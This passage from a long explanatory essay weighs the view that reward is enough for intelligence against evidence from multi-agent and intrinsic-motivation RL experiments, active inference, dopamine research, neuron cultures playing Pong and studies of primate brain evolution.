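The box riding surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Agents could ride boxes because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

The reward stayed the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why ramps came after shelters. Each strategy earned reward only because of what the other side had just learned. The physical world also mattered. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders just ran away carrying boxes as shields. Learning was also extremely slow, taking 380 million games of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion steps.

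For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents with a curiosity reward for reaching states they had seldom visited. When "state" meant only the positions of the boxes, these agents moved the boxes a great deal. When it meant everything the agent could observe, they mostly left the boxes alone, because they could reach new states without moving them. The researchers therefore had to specify that the boxes mattered to get the curious agents to use them, whereas the hiders and seekers learned to use them by competing.

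Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five new tasks. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than the curious and untrained agents on three of them, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. But they were slightly slower than untrained agents at learning to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the skill was too entangled with the rest of the agents' behaviour to be reused easily. An autocurriculum can thus produce an impressive sequence of strategies without an ability that carries over to other problems.

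A stricter test of what other agents contribute keeps the reward and the final task the same and changes only the other agents that the agent learns alongside. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents were young clams that could swim until they chose to settle, then stayed put and filtered food for the rest of a 250-step episode. Patches of extra nutrients lay more than ten steps away, out of sight.

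Suppose a settled clam earns a reward of 1 per step, or 2 next to a patch. Settling in open water at step 1 earns 249, and settling there ten steps later earns 239, so a learner that follows its own results will settle earlier and earlier. It will never discover that swimming to a patch and settling at step 20 would have earned 460.

In a crowd, however, clams whose shells touched earned nothing, so they moved outwards to find space, and some reached the patches. In Malthusian RL, a group that earns more on one of many simulated islands has more members there in later episodes, so success leads to crowding and the old strategy stops working.

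Leibo and colleagues then tested each clam alone. Those that had learned in crowds of changing size swam straight to a patch. Those that had always been alone settled immediately, and adding a curiosity reward led them to the patches only occasionally. Clams that had learned in crowds of exactly 32 also found the patches, but less consistently, and their performance eventually fell back to the level of those that settled immediately.

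This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that other agents can teach a skill that reward alone does not. The clams earned reward for the same things in every condition, and the best solitary strategy was available to all of them. But the result depends on the map. Crowding pushes clams outwards, and the patches happened to be further out. If the best food had been in the middle, crowding would have driven the clams away from it.

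In a second game, agents ate two kinds of shrub and earned more reward the longer they kept to one kind. Eating one kind also helped the other to grow, so specialists in different shrubs benefited each other. Leibo and colleagues found that four species, each with its own neural network, earned more per agent than a single species whose members shared one. A shared network had to encode both specialisms, and each agent had to work out which to use. With separate networks, different species could drift towards different roles. Reward drove all of this learning, but the division of agents into species affected how much they earned.

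A more recent experiment also used multiple agents, but made each agent's reward depend partly on the others' payoffs. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 agents a different combination of six genes, each of which had two variants. In every encounter, an agent could give up c of its own payoff to add b to the other's. Its reward was its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by h, the share of genes they had in common. Helping therefore changes an agent's reward by hb − c. If c is 1 and b is 2, helping increases the reward only when the two agents share more than half their genes.

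The agents learned to do this, in line with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule for when animals should help their relatives. Without the shared reward, they all learned to be selfish. The result isn't trivial, because the agents weren't told who their relatives were and had to learn how to treat each opponent separately. But the rule follows directly from the reward that Rosseau and colleagues chose, and the agents only had to pick one of two actions. Rosseau and colleagues expect this kind of reward to start an arms race of increasingly complex strategies in a world with food, fighting and reproduction, but they left that experiment as planned future work. The completed experiments are better evidence that reward shapes social behaviour than that social life creates intelligence.

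### Searching for novelty

Other researchers have tried dropping the goal altogether. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. One method kept the controllers whose robots finished nearest to the exit, while their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and kept those whose robots finished somewhere new. In the harder of their two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, and the search for the exit succeeded in only 3.

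The maze was deceptive because distance to the exit was a poor measure of progress. For example, a score based on distance would favour a robot stuck behind a wall two metres from the exit over one ten metres away on the only path there. Novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end, because many have already been there.

This result counts against using a misleading measure of progress, but less against reward itself. The goal was to get out of the maze, and distance from the exit was the experimenters' guess at a helpful signal. A reward of 1 for getting out would have described the goal correctly, but would have given as little guidance as the combination lock does. Novelty search supplied that guidance, partly because Lehman and Stanley judged novelty only by the robot's final position, and the maze had a limited number of positions. The same kind of choice helped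 the curious agents in hide-and-seek learn to move boxes.

### Minimising surprise

SMiRL, or surprise-minimising RL, works the other way round. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for staying in familiar states:

r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and p is a model that the agent fits to the states it has seen so far in the episode. Suppose that in a game of Tetris the model gives a probability of 1/2 to a nearly empty board and 1/32 to a tall pile. The rewards in bits are −1 and −5, so the agent will try to keep the board nearly empty.

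Because the model changes as the agent gains experience, the same board can yield different rewards at different times. Berseth and colleagues therefore included the model's parameters in the agent's state, which makes the reward Markov.

After enough training, the surprise-minimising Tetris agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing. It did as well as an agent that received a penalty of −1 for losing. Agents that sought novelty instead made increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In the video game Doom, surprise-minimising agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while novelty-seekers jumped off.

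SMiRL uses surprise in the ordinary statistical sense and has no built-in preference for food or warmth, so the dark-room problem fully applies to it. Berseth and colleagues accept this and intend the method for unstable worlds, which become less predictable unless the agent acts.

Berseth and colleagues also proposed measuring how unstable a world is by comparing trained agents with one that acts at random. In Tetris, where the falling blocks create disorder whatever the agent does, the surprise-minimiser's states had an entropy 11.9 lower than the random agent's, while a novelty-seeker's was only 1.5 higher. In the Atari game Berzerk, where little happens unless the agent makes it happen, the surprise-minimiser's was only 2.9 lower and the novelty-seeker's was 17.2 higher. An agent therefore needs skill to create order in Tetris and variety in Berzerk. On this basis, the researchers expected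 SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

Rewarding an agent for low surprise produces much more skill in a world that keeps becoming disordered than in a calm one.

Seeking and avoiding surprise can also work together. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the only quiet room lay behind doors that moved between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added reward for visiting new places, the agent learned to accept surprises during the search so that its future would be predictable. The two rewards don't cancel out, because novelty depends on everything the agent has seen in training, while SMiRL's surprise depends only on the current episode.

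### Maximising the variety of future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents should try to increase entropy. Their maximum occupancy principle treats food and safety as means to keep moving, and makes varied movement itself the goal. The agent maximises:

V = E Σₜ γᵗ [αH(Aₜ | sₜ) + βH(Sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

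- H(Aₜ | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in its current state.
- H(Sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state once the agent has acted. It is high where the world is unpredictable.
- α and β set how much each kind of entropy counts, and γ is the discount factor.
- E is the average over the paths that the agent might take.

In an open space without dangers, this produces random behaviour. The behaviour changes when the agent can die, because a dead agent has only one "action", staying put, so its entropy is zero for ever.

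Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9. An agent that is safe and always has four moves can choose among them at random, which gives 2 bits per step and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits in total. Now suppose the agent is starving, and one of its four moves leads to food and lasting safety while the other three lead to death. Choosing at random gives 2 bits now and a one-in-four chance of 0.9 × 20 = 18 bits later, for an average of 6.5. Always choosing the food gives 0 bits now and 18 later. The best policy chooses the food more than 99.99% of the time, so an agent that maximizes only entropy can still act almost deterministically when it is starving.

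Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared occupancy agents with reward maximisers, which they made act randomly just often enough that both kinds lived equally long on average. In an arena of four rooms with food in each, the occupancy agent visited every room, while an agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source. In another world, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The occupancy mouse cleared the way by leading the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive also led the cat around the obstacle, but went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

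In these small worlds, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated the best policies from a full description of the environment, so the results show which behaviour the objective favours, not how an agent would learn it. They also trained a four-legged robot by trial and error, without external reward, and it learned to stay upright, walk, jump and spin.

The agents in these experiments avoid death largely because of how the designer represents it. If a dead agent could still choose among four useless actions, it would collect 2 bits of entropy per step and have no reason to avoid dying. In the robot experiment, the designers decided that the robot dies when its body touches the ground. This is a reasonable way to represent a fatal fall, but it has much of the same effect as a reward for staying upright.

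The state-entropy term can also be misleading. In one experiment, an agent shared its world with a randomly moving "pet" and could open a fence to let it roam. The fence was open about half the time with β at 0 and almost always with β at 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent's score rose because the pet's position became less predictable, so the agent would have opened the fence for anything else that moved at random.

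### When opposite objectives produce similar behaviour

SMiRL lowers the entropy of the states an agent visits, while maximum occupancy raises the entropy of its future paths. Both produce agents that avoid danger and look alive, which suggests that entropy itself does not explain this behaviour.

The occupancy and surprise objectives measure different things, so an agent could partly satisfy both by choosing freely among many moves that all keep its surroundings orderly. The objectives lead to different behaviour when the agent is safe. When balancing a pole on a cart, the occupancy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, whereas a surprise-minimiser would presumably hold it still.

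Near danger, the two objectives lead to similar behaviour, because death or disorder is bad under both. In a world without danger, neither requires much skill, since the occupancy agent wanders at random and the surprise-minimiser can sit still. The agents' most lifelike behaviour therefore depends on worlds where a careless agent soon gets into trouble.

The cat-and-mouse experiment gives some support to the claim in the pebble example. In the same simulated world, a mouse with the goal of variety and a mouse with the goal of survival both learned the central skill of leading the cat away from the food. The support is limited because both goals required the mouse to stay alive. A stronger test would check whether the skill still appeared with a goal that had little to do with survival, such as collecting round pebbles.

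*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) proposes a way to unify maximum occupancy with active inference, arguing that both kinds of agent maximise entropy subject to a constraint that keeps them alive. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the main difference Kiefer sees is that the constraint is an explicit preference in active inference, but is implicit in maximum occupancy's rule that dead agents have no choices. This seems right, and it means that entropy explains why the agents' behaviour varies, while the constraint explains most of its apparent purpose.

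### Active inference in competition

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also compared the two approaches directly. Their world was a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it had any. Each step used one unit of energy, and finding food restored up to 15.

The active-inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. It settled near one food source, where it could eat and check whether there was food. The occupancy agent kept moving between the two corners when it had energy to spare and headed for food when it didn't.

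Active-inference agents have a setting for how strictly they choose the best action. When the active-inference agent was set to act about as randomly as the occupancy agent and lived about as long, it made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, against the occupancy agent's 13.3. With stricter choices, it lived longer but explored less. It covered less of the grid than the occupancy agent at every setting.

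Whether this counts as a victory depends on what one wants. The occupancy agent maximises something close to movement, so it does well when researchers count trips. An animal in a dangerous forest might do better to stay near a reliable source of food. Moreno-Bote also helped to develop maximum occupancy. All the uncertainty in the grid was at the two sources, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference to explore more widely in a world with more to find out.

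The experiment included no agent that maximised an ordinary reward. However, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had already proved that, in a fully predictable world with discounting, an active-inference agent whose only goal is to avoid death behaves exactly like an RL agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive, so neither could outperform the other in such a world.

Some work presented as active inference is partly RL. According to Berseth and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) trained policies with RL and expressed the goal as a set of desired observations. A good score for such an agent is evidence for combining the two approaches, but doesn't show that reward is the wrong starting point.

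*AXIOM* (2025) introduced an active-inference agent that learns video games from the pixels on the screen. It also introduced a benchmark called Gameworld 10k, which measures how well an agent can play within 10,000 interactions. That is far fewer than the billions of steps in hide-and-seek, though the Gameworld games are much simpler.

The agent's model assumes from the start that the picture consists of separate objects, that these objects move in a few typical ways, such as falling, sliding or bouncing, and that only some interactions between them matter. These assumptions are true of most simple games, so an agent that has them can skip a lot of learning. The agent adds new objects and types of movement to its model as it meets them.

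They also make it hard to credit active inference with the speed. An RL agent that starts from raw pixels has to discover objects for itself, and would probably learn more slowly even if its objective were just as good. A fairer test would give an RL agent the same object model and change only the rule for choosing actions. *AXIOM* also describes a model that learns how rewards depend on objects and actions, so its agent still uses reward. If built-in knowledge explains most of the advantage, engineers will have learned that the starting structure matters a lot, whichever theory they prefer.

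### From simulated worlds to natural ones

Supporters of "reward is enough" could argue that nearly all of these experiments fit their view. SMiRL rewards its agents for low surprise and trains them with standard RL algorithms. The curious agents received rewards for novelty, and the four-legged robot also learned to maximise entropy through an RL algorithm. Even novelty search uses a score to decide which controllers survive.

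The claim is correct if "reward" means any number that an agent or a search process tries to increase. But that definition covers both seeking surprise and avoiding it, so it is little help in predicting what an agent will do. The informative details of each experiment are the agent's reward, its world and the other agents in it.

Simulations are good at showing that one of these factors matters when the others stay the same. Because the solitary clams and the crowded ones earned food in the same way, their different results must come from how they trained. But few of these experiments vary two factors at once, so they can't show whether company matters more than terrain, or whether a crowd would still help in a world with better clues. Training every combination of two rewards, two terrains and two group sizes would need only eight conditions and could start to answer these questions.

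Even a perfect simulation can show only that a process is able to produce a skill, not that animals or people acquired the skill that way. Leibo and colleagues were partly interested in how humans spread from Africa into deserts and the Arctic. They suspect that growing populations pushed people into new places, and the clam experiment shows that crowding can have this effect when curiosity does not. But larger populations may also innovate because they forget fewer techniques or have more ideas to combine. Leibo and colleagues accept that each of these explanations could account for the link between group size and innovation, and that all of them may be true. Finding out which are true requires evidence about real people and animals.

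## Evidence from brains, animals and evolution

The best biological evidence for the reward account comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the activity of many of these neurons is much like the result of a calculation that computer scientists had already used in RL programs.

### Dopamine and prediction error

The calculation came from animal psychology. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts coming on with the tone, the rat learns almost nothing about the light, even though food always follows it, because the tone already predicts the food. Psychologists call this effect blocking. They concluded that animals learn from prediction errors, the differences between what they expect and what happens.

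In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to events that unfold over time, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Their method calculates a reward prediction error, δ, at every step:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the value function. Ignoring discounting, δ is 0.2 for the Go move that raised the estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7.

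Suppose a monkey sees a light at unpredictable times and gets a drop of juice worth 1 a moment later. With γ at 1 for simplicity:

- Before the monkey has learned anything, the juice is unexpected, so δ is 1 when it arrives.
- After learning, the light has a value of 1. The monkey can't predict the light, so δ is 1 when it comes on. When the juice arrives, δ is 1 − 1 = 0.
- If the juice doesn't arrive, δ is 0 − 1 = −1.

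In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more for an unexpected reward or a signal that predicted one, didn't change their firing for a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment but used light to switch on the rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats learned about the second signal after all. Other researchers briefly silenced the neurons, and the animals learned as though a reward had been worse than expected.

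This is strong evidence that brains use something like an RL algorithm, but it doesn't show that everything in the brain learns from this signal. Rats and people both have the signal, so it can't by itself explain why only people do algebra.

### What dopamine carries besides reward

Dopamine neurons are more varied than the 1997 result suggested. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the reward-error pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. Many other dopamine neurons don't show it.

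Some discrepancies need only a small change to the theory. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be zero. One explanation is that the rat's estimate of value rises faster as the rat gets closer to the goal. If the estimates along the way are 1, 2, 4 and 8, each increase is larger than the last, so the errors grow too.

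Other results are harder to reconcile with a single number for reward. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* describes evidence from rats and humans that dopamine neurons respond when an expected reward changes in kind but not in value. An animal might expect one flavour of drink and get another that it likes equally well. Learning the flavour is useful because an animal that has stored only the drink's value can't adjust when it stops liking that flavour.

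*Reward Bases* proposes that the brain keeps a separate value for each type of reward. Suppose one path leads to 4 units of food and another to 4 units of water. A hungry animal might weight food at 1 and water at 0.2, so the paths are worth 4 and 0.8. When it becomes thirsty, the weights swap and it chooses the water without any new learning. Vamplew and colleagues made the same argument for vector rewards. Preliminary evidence fits the model, since some dopamine neurons carried errors mainly about one type of reward. An earlier study found that food and water put directly into the stomach activated separate groups of neurons.

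Dopamine also responds to prediction errors unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) trained rats to associate one neutral signal with another before either was linked to food. A rat might hear a tone followed by a click. If the click later comes to predict food, the rat will also expect food after the tone, so it must have learned the link between the two sounds. Dopamine release in two brain regions tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral signals and, later, their errors in predicting reward. An agent that learned only from reward would have learned nothing in the first stage, because it received none.

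Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues report a similar finding about actions in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either greatly improve the standard reward-error theory or abandon it.

At least for rats, these results count against one sense of "sufficient", that an individual needs no training signal except reward. They are compatible with another sense, that abilities exist because they serve reward, since a rat that knows which sounds go together will find food faster when one of those sounds starts to signal it.

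### Byrnes's argument for several learning signals

In *Reward is not enough*, a 2021 essay with the same title as Glukhov's paper, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a brain trained by one reward signal wouldn't work. He asked readers to imagine designing the brain of a young songbird, which already has a circuit that measures how good a song sounds. The designer has to choose the reward.

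Suppose song quality runs from 0 to 10, the bird sings at 2, and an hour of foraging earns a reward of 5. If the reward for singing equals its quality, an hour of practice earns 2, so the bird goes foraging and never improves. If the reward is instead 10 minus the quality, practice earns 8 and the bird practices, but the part of its brain that controls the voice learns to sing worse.

A reward for improvement doesn't work either. A bird that improves by only 0.01 an hour would get almost no reward for practising, even though it needs the practice most. The designer could make the bird want to sing well, as a person might want to get out of debt, only if the bird could form such a thought, and Byrnes doubts that most birds can. Even if they could, genes would have no obvious way to find the thought in the brain and mark it as desirable.

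Byrnes's solution uses two signals. The part of the brain that controls the voice receives the quality of the song, so it learns to sing better. The part that chooses between practice and foraging receives 10 minus the quality, so it chooses practice while the song is poor. Once the quality reaches 9, practice is worth only 1 and the bird goes foraging. Byrnes cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that real songbirds have this arrangement.

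A far-sighted agent might manage with one reward. If good singing eventually attracts a mate, a perfect maximiser would practise through months of bad singing. But a young bird can't learn to do this from its own experience, because it would have to finish practising before it found out that practice helps. The agent with the combination lock has the same problem. Evolution can provide the guidance because earlier birds that practised left more offspring.

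Byrnes's second example is about perception. Ned goes camping, hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose a single learning rule changes every connection in his brain to make the bad experience less likely. Ned will be less keen on camping, as the designer intended. But he will also be less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider.

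In the example, the brain works out the punishment from what it sees, so a man who fails to see the spider isn't punished. If the punishment came from the bite instead, the pain might correct his mistake. Byrnes concludes that perception has to learn from some signal other than reward, such as how well it predicts the next sensation.

He thinks brains work this way:

- Early sensory processing learns by prediction, without reward.
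- Some higher visual areas have their own signal, which rewards them for noticing important things, whether good or bad.
- The amygdala and several other areas that help to assess situations each have a separate training signal.
- The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the rewards, learn little or nothing. If they learned to maximise a signal that they calculate themselves, they could simply set it high.

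Separate signals can also conflict. Byrnes describes knowing that a narrow footbridge was safe but turning back because his brainstem had assessed it as dangerous.

He argues from these examples that Silver and colleagues face a dilemma. If "reward" means evolutionary success, then reward was trivially enough to produce perception and language, because evolution produced them. But their claim is mostly false of real brains if "reward" means a single signal that an individual learns from during its life.

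The second half of the dilemma is convincing, and the dopamine results since 2021 have strengthened it. The first half is less convincing. Everyone accepts that evolution produced language, but language might have evolved because it helped people reproduce, or partly as a by-product of something else. It's also unclear whether a very different goal in the same environment would have produced similar abilities, as the pebble example predicts.

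Byrnes anticipated the reply that a brain with several learning signals is still an RL system, just a more sophisticated one. He was willing to accept this but said it wasn't the impression he got from Silver and colleagues' paper. Their position allows for other learning signals, so a brain that uses several doesn't contradict it, but engineers can't conclude from it that reward is the only signal a learner needs. Byrnes expects a general AI to run an RL algorithm alongside parts that learn by prediction.

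### Where an animal's rewards come from

Homeostatic accounts propose that if the brainstem and hypothalamus calculate rewards, they do so from the state of the body. An animal has to keep quantities such as its temperature, water and energy near set points. In these accounts, it finds an outcome rewarding when the outcome moves those quantities closer to their set points.

Hamidi and Deacon cite a 2014 theory by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin that combines the separate needs into one number, called drive. In a simplified version, the drive D is the sum of the squared distances from each set point, and the reward is the amount by which drive falls:

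r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's set point is 37 degrees and its temperature is 39, so its drive is 2² = 4. A cold drink brings it down to 38, where the drive is 1, so the reward is 3. If the animal were already at 37, the same drink would take it to 36 and the reward would be −1.

The animal can't increase its total reward by making itself ill and then recovering. Warming from 37 to 39°C gives a reward of −4 now, and cooling back down gives +4 at the next step, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 3.6. Without the penalty for moving away from the set point, the animal could gain reward by repeatedly making itself ill and recovering, like the marathon runner who repeatedly slows down so that she can improve.

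This helps answer the objection that explaining behaviour by reward is circular, because a biologist can measure an animal's temperature before offering it a drink and use the result to predict whether it will accept. But the theory works best for needs such as thirst. It explains play, curiosity and singing less well, unless a theorist adds set points for those too, which would bring the circularity back.

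The set points play much the same role as preferences in active inference, and their origin also needs explaining. Hamidi and Deacon note that RL takes the reward as given, while homeostatic theories derive it from set points and attribute the set points to evolution. But evolution by natural selection can start only once something exists that maintains itself and makes copies with variations, so it can't explain how the first such thing arose.

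Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in thermodynamics. A candle flame is an organised process that ends itself by using up its wax, whereas a living thing uses energy to preserve the conditions it needs. Their candidate for the simplest system that does this combines two chemical processes. In one, a set of molecules speed up one another's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone would soon stop, but the container keeps the first set of molecules from spreading out, and those molecules keep producing material to repair the container. Such a system can succeed or fail at continuing to exist, even though nobody has set it a goal.

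Hamidi and Deacon accept that they haven't shown how a similar process could work in a brain. Their question matters less to some versions of the reward account than to others. A squirrel's hunger can explain why it remembers where its nuts are, even if nobody knows how life began. But a theory that treats reproductive success as the original reward has to start with organisms that already reproduce, so it can't explain why there are any agents in the first place.

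### Neurons that learn to play Pong

Active inference has also been tested on living neurons. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong. Friston was one of the ten authors, and several others worked for Cortical Labs, an Australian company that develops the technology.

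The researchers grew a layer of roughly a million human or mouse cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture with signals for the ball's position. The position of the active electrode represented the ball's height, and a pulse rate between 4 and 40 per second represented its distance. The computer moved the paddle up or down according to activity in other parts of the culture.

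The neurons received no food, dopamine or other obvious reward for hitting the ball. After a hit, every sensory electrode delivered the same brief burst of regular pulses. After a miss, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues inferred from the free energy principle that neurons act to avoid unpredictable input. If so, the cultures should learn to hit the ball.

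In 20-minute sessions, both types of culture had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Three controls didn't improve: chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. The human cultures started worse than the chips without cells but finished better than all the controls.

The improvement had a t value of 6.15 over 101 sessions with mouse cells and 10.44 over 138 sessions with human cells. If these were paired tests, the average gains were about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of the gains, which are fairly large effects. However, the 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so they weren't independent, and treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The cultures also seemed to start over at each session and showed no reliable learning from one day to the next.

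A second experiment compared three responses to a miss. Some cultures received random pulses, some received silence, and a third group received no feedback because the ball bounced and carried on. Only the cultures with random pulses improved significantly over time. The silent group still did better than the group without feedback, perhaps because the ball's restart in a random direction was itself unpredictable.

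This fits the free energy principle, but it also fits other explanations. The random pulses had twice the voltage of the regular ones and lasted 40 times as long, so the cultures may have responded to the pulses' strength or duration rather than their unpredictability. Kagan and colleagues also note that rapid, regular pulses may strengthen whatever connections have just been active, which would be reinforcement in a fairly literal sense. A better test would use pulses of the same number, strength and duration after hits and misses, and vary only the regularity of their timing.

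The entropy measurements were also mixed. The entropy of the cultures' own activity rose after random pulses, as predicted, but it rose even more after silence, although the cultures learned less from silence than from random pulses. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive.

Most of the published criticism concerned the language. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), a group of 30 scientists including Balci and Ben Hamed disputed the claim that the cultures had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had already described the results as interesting but simple circuit responses. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, to mean responding to sensory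 impressions through adaptive internal processes. They also acknowledged leaving out some earlier work that the critics had identified. Their definition of "sentience" is clear, but it's so far from the ordinary meaning that the original paper's title was bound to mislead people.

Cortical Labs later compared the cultures with three standard deep RL algorithms. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture played in 20 minutes. The cultures ended with more hits per rally, even when the algorithms received only the position of the ball. With much longer training, the algorithms overtook the cultures. The comparison suggests that neurons can adapt quickly to a small task. It doesn't show that avoiding surprise is a better objective than reward, because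 the cultures and the algorithms differed in almost every other way.

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested perception without action. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, the cultures received a mixture of signals from two hidden sources. In earlier experiments of this kind, some neurons had come to respond mainly to one source. This is evidence that neurons can learn about the causes of their input without reward, but these experiments don't test whether neurons act to avoid surprise.

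UC Santa Cruz (2026) reported that organoids, small clumps of brain tissue, learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart. They succeeded 46% of the time when the training signals adapted to their performance, compared with 4.5% when the signals were random. Feedback linked to performance matters, but a theorist could describe it either as reward or as a way of making the world more predictable.

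### Food, company and the size of brains

Experiments on a few cells can't show why some species became so much more intelligent than others. Biologists have usually looked for the answer in the physical environment or in social life.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed the social brain hypothesis, that primates evolved large brains to cope with complicated social groups. He found that species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. The number of relationships rises quickly as a group grows. Five animals form 10 pairs, but 50 form 1,225, and an animal may benefit from knowing who is friends with whom.

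Evans and colleagues are too confident when they rely on this work to claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species, allowing for body size and shared ancestry, and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other measures of social life did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight.

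Fruit is harder to find than leaves, so fruit-eaters may need better memories and more skill. But fruit also contains more energy, so it may only have fuelled larger brains that animals used for something else. Brain size is also a crude measure of intelligence, and a defender of Dunbar's hypothesis can reply that it concerns the neocortex, not the whole brain. DeCasien's result therefore weakens the social explanation but does not establish that foraging is the right one.

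In a 2018 paper, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner used a mathematical model to try to separate causes from correlations. In the model, an individual divides its energy between growing its brain, growing its body and reproducing, and a larger brain helps it get more energy. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60% of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food without help, 30% involved cooperating against nature, and 10% involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant.

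Cooperation on its own made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could save energy by relying on the skills of others. This result is relevant to the view that intelligence comes mainly from society. But the percentages are the mixture that best reproduces human brain and body size, given the model's assumptions about how much energy brains use and what they can do. They aren't measurements of how our ancestors spent their time. The model is also compatible with a role for culture, since it works best when people can keep acquiring difficult skills, and they may do so by learning from one another.

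In González-Forero's newer model, published in 2024, the brain expands without direct selection for larger brains. Selection acts on fertility, and brain size increases because the two traits become genetically linked during development, provided that life is ecologically challenging and culture seems to accumulate. If the model is right, the human brain may be partly a by-product of selection on fertility.

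Comparisons of abilities support the social account more strongly than comparisons of brain size do. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, such as finding hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools. But the children were right about 74% of the time on social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, while the apes were right 33% to 36% of the time.

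Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people evolved special skills for learning from others, which later allow them to do better at everything else. The similar scores on the physical tests make it less likely that children had become better at all kinds of thinking. But humans ran the tests, which may have made the social ones easier for children. The children had also grown up among people who taught and talked to them, so upbringing may partly explain the difference.

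In 2018, Benjamin Ashton and colleagues found that wild Australian magpies living in larger groups did better on four cognitive tests. The difference appeared as young birds grew up, which suggests that living in a large group helps an individual develop its abilities during its lifetime. This supports the society explanation somewhat more directly than a comparison between species does, although the researchers didn't assign the birds to groups at random.

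### Why these comparisons can't identify an objective

The debate over whether eating fruit or living in groups made primates clever is about which problems brains evolved to solve, not whether they evolved to maximise reward. In either case, Silver and colleagues can say that cleverness helped primates to reproduce, by helping them to eat or to find allies. A supporter of the free energy principle could say that it kept them within the states they needed to survive. González-Forero and Gardner's 2018 model can't be used to settle the matter, because it assumes that individuals divide their energy in the way that gives them the most offspring.

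Comparing more species won't remove this difficulty, because they all evolved under natural selection. Biologists can compare fruit-eaters with leaf-eaters, but they have no animals that evolved under a different objective, such as collecting round pebbles.

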